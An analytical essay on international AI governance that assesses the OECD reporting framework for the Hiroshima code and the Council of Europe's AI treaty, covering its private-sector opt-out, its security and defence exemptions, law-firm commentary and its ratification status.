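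### What unverified answers are worth

Supporters of the framework argue that a common set of questions spreads good practice and saves companies from describing the same work differently for each government. A Microsoft executive made the second point in the OECD's announcement of its analysis. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, called the framework a promising potential tool for coherent global governance. In July 2026, Salesforce presented it as a remedy for fragmented rules. These supporters all either file reports or speak for companies that might. Their approval suggests that companies find the reporting burden tolerable, but it is weak evidence of how much the public learns from the reports.

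There is better evidence of benefits inside companies, which they could gain even if nobody outside read their reports. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

Companies that keep records for the EU AI Act can reuse them for the OECD framework, which makes reporting less work. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that in the first reports, companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. But the voluntary framework adds less the more a report repeats what the law already requires, so it should add most where no such law applies.

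Voluntary texts can still acquire some legal force. CSIS suggested in 2024 that companies might refer to the Hiroshima code in private contracts and that courts might consider it in liability cases. If a customer made a supplier's answers part of a contract, a false answer could have much more serious consequences for the supplier than removal from the OECD's website.

CAIDP called the first reports "a meaningful step" towards accountability, but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give human rights the legal protection they need. It wants governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. Business customers can demand evidence before signing a contract, but someone who loses a job or a loan because of an algorithm usually can't, so CAIDP's objection is stronger for people harmed by AI systems.

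Bogen and colleagues propose a smaller change, in which companies would say which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who did the work and what they found. This would keep the framework voluntary and let readers see which claims had been tested.

According to the OECD, participants strongly objected to ranking the reports because rankings could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable while nobody checks the answers, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. Independent checks would remove much of the advantage of hiding weaknesses.

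## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

A company can ignore the Hiroshima code without breaking any law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention does create legal duties, but for governments.

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, the UK, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces. It drafts treaties, and each government decides whether to join them. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that apply directly to companies.

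The Council of Europe began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and a new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. The Council's 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended as observers, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with participants, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Companies said little, because American firms expected no new rules from the treaty and firms in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

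### What governments take on

Most duties in the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* begin with the words "Each Party shall". Governments must keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations (Article 4) and seek to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts (Article 5). Articles 7 to 13 add seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

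The later articles are more concrete:

- Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, people need enough information to contest a decision and an authority to which they can complain.
- Article 15 requires procedural safeguards and, where appropriate, a notice telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Article 16 requires measures to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate.
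- Article 24 requires each Party to report on its measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that.
- Article 26 requires independent oversight by one or more bodies with adequate powers, expertise and resources.

Governments have a lot of freedom in how they implement the treaty. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe also accepts guidance and other non-binding measures, and states that the treaty creates no new human rights. The treaty sets no fines. The Parties meet in a conference that can make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

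### Covington's reading

Covington's lawyers covered the treaty's adoption on 17 May 2024 in a short post on Inside Privacy (2024). They wrote that the treaty is "not directly applicable to businesses", which is probably what most clients wanted to know. This is correct, since a company cannot breach the treaty. They added that governments must implement "laws or other legal measures" to give it effect, which is slightly too strong because non-binding measures can count. Later they used the treaty's broader wording, "legislative, administrative or other measures".

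The post's most ambitious claim is that the treaty represents an international consensus on the key aspects of AI legislation "likely to emerge" in these countries. The treaty is a reasonable guide to the subjects a future law might cover, such as transparency, discrimination and risk assessment, but its principles are too general to be a good guide to what the law will require. It is also a poor predictor of whether a country will pass a law. The UK, for example, signed in September 2024 and still has no AI bill.

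The lawyers also listed similarities with the EU AI Act. The two definitions of an AI system match closely because both come from the OECD's. The themes also overlap, and both texts call for stricter measures where the risks are greater. But the treaty, unlike the Act, leaves each government to decide which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. The treaty also bans nothing itself, and Article 16 only requires governments to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed. The post omits this difference from the Act. The lawyers wrote that governments must adopt measures requiring "entities" to manage risk, but Article 16 does not specify who must manage it.

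Covington & Burling is right that governments have leeway on remedies and oversight. Article 14 requires remedies only as far as a state's international obligations already do, and in a way that fits its legal system. However, the post doesn't mention that while a government can choose which body oversees AI, it must have one, and that body can't take orders from the ministry it is supposed to check.

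### The choice over private companies

According to the post, the treaty covers AI "in both the public and private sectors". That is true, but governments can treat the two very differently. Article 3 sets out the arrangement:

1. Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. This covers a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry.
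2. Under Article 3(1)(b), a Party must also "address risks and impacts" from other private companies, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.
3. The Party must declare how it will do so. It can apply the duties in Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures".
4. It makes the declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Neither option lets it depart from its existing human rights obligations.

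The second option is still a legal obligation, and the Party has to report on what it has done. But the explanatory report allows a government to meet it through voluntary measures, without new legislation.

Norway, Ukraine and the EU have each declared their choice. Norway said it would apply the treaty's duties to private companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it will apply the duties through the AI Act.

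Covington's post does not mention the choice. Gibson Dunn's June 2024 client alert, also called *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions it, so a short summary could have included it.

### One hiring system, two states

The Council of Europe's explanatory report includes recruitment among the areas where using AI could lead to human rights violations. A supermarket chain might, for instance, use AI to rank job applications and reject a woman whom the system ranked low.

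A state that has made Norway's choice needs measures to ensure that the supermarket chain's use of the system respects the ban on discrimination. It also needs measures to assess the risks, which might include testing the system for bias against women before the chain first uses it. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the chain must keep records under national rules, and the applicant should have access to enough information to contest her rejection. She must also have somewhere to complain. Her case against the chain would rest on national law, and if that law gave her no way to complain, the state, not the chain, would be in breach of the treaty.

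A state that has made Ukraine's choice must still address the risks of hiring systems, but it might do so through its discrimination law and a voluntary code for recruiters. The applicant could then sue for discrimination, but Article 14 would not oblige the government to ensure she got the information she might need to win. Other Parties could argue at their conference that the code was too weak for the treaty's purpose, but they could not order the government to replace it.

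The second state may have good laws, such as Britain's safeguards for automated decisions. The treaty would not stop a later government from weakening such protections for private hiring, as long as it still addressed the risks and met its other human rights obligations. If the same system ranked applicants for a government ministry, the treaty's full duties would apply in both states.

### Did flexibility cost too much?

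The private-sector choice came out of a long dispute. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding duties only for public bodies and their contractors. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that these four countries and Israel had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The final text is closer to the American position, though the European Commission won the requirement that each government declare its choice.

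The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. On 11 March 2024, the first day of the last negotiating session, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". It objected that the provisions were so general and declarative that countries would apply them differently. This objection is difficult to reconcile with Covington's view of the treaty as a guide to future national laws. The EDPS also said that limiting the treaty to public bodies would contradict the negotiators' instructions, and it was "deeply concerned" that the draft prohibited no uses of AI.

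The final text partly addresses the point about public bodies, because it requires governments to do something about private companies. It does much less to address the other two points. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the finished draft but said that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole", and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the level of protection had fallen during the talks.

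Critics also object to the national security exemption, which the EDPS statement did not raise. In AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024), campaigners and academics called on negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law, so the exemption is not quite "blanket", but they are exempt from the treaty's own duties on risk assessment, information and complaints. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, such as using facial recognition to find a burglar, but it may not cover an intelligence agency that uses the same software to protect national security.

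Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty entirely. Covington's post mentioned the exceptions for national security and research but not the one for defence. The research exception applies only to systems not yet available for use, and only if testing them could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The politics of the security exemption were less predictable than those of the private-sector choice. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without taking on significant obligations. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the United States gave way.

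The main defence of this flexibility is that it allowed more countries to join the treaty. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, argued in Swissinfo's *AI regulation* that other countries would not be inclined to sign a text written only for Europe. EU negotiators could accept this because the AI Act would protect people in the EU regardless of the treaty's terms. The flexibility mainly disadvantages people outside the EU, but a stricter treaty would not have helped them either if their governments had refused to join.

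The evidence so far only partly supports the defence. Of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped draft the treaty, five have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None has ratified it. US ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Swissinfo considered very unlikely even before the treaty was finished.

### Who is bound

Covington's May 2024 post describes the treaty as "legally binding on the signatories". This is wrong. Signing shows that a government intends to join, and under general treaty law it should not then act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty's duties begin only after the government ratifies and the treaty enters into force. (The post also gives the Council of Europe both 46 and 47 members; 46 is right, as Russia's membership ended in 2022.)

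The firm corrected the point about signatories six months later in *International*, an article for the legal publisher DataGuidance. Cooper, Young and Choi (2024) explained that the treaty would bind only states that had ratified it, that it prescribes no penalties, and that its influence would depend on domestic enforcement. But they still did not mention the private-sector choice, and they wrongly named Canada, Australia, Japan and Mexico among the first ten signatories. The ten were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the UK, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

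Covington's forecasts about the treaty have had mixed results. The firm reported that the EU would implement the treaty through the AI Act, and the EU has declared that it will. It expected federal countries such as the United States to struggle with ratification, which fits events so far. It also thought the UK would probably ratify the treaty and then implement it through planned AI legislation, but the UK has done neither.

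On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, not including Australia or Mexico. Albania signed most recently, in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so in December 2026 it binds nobody, including the EU.
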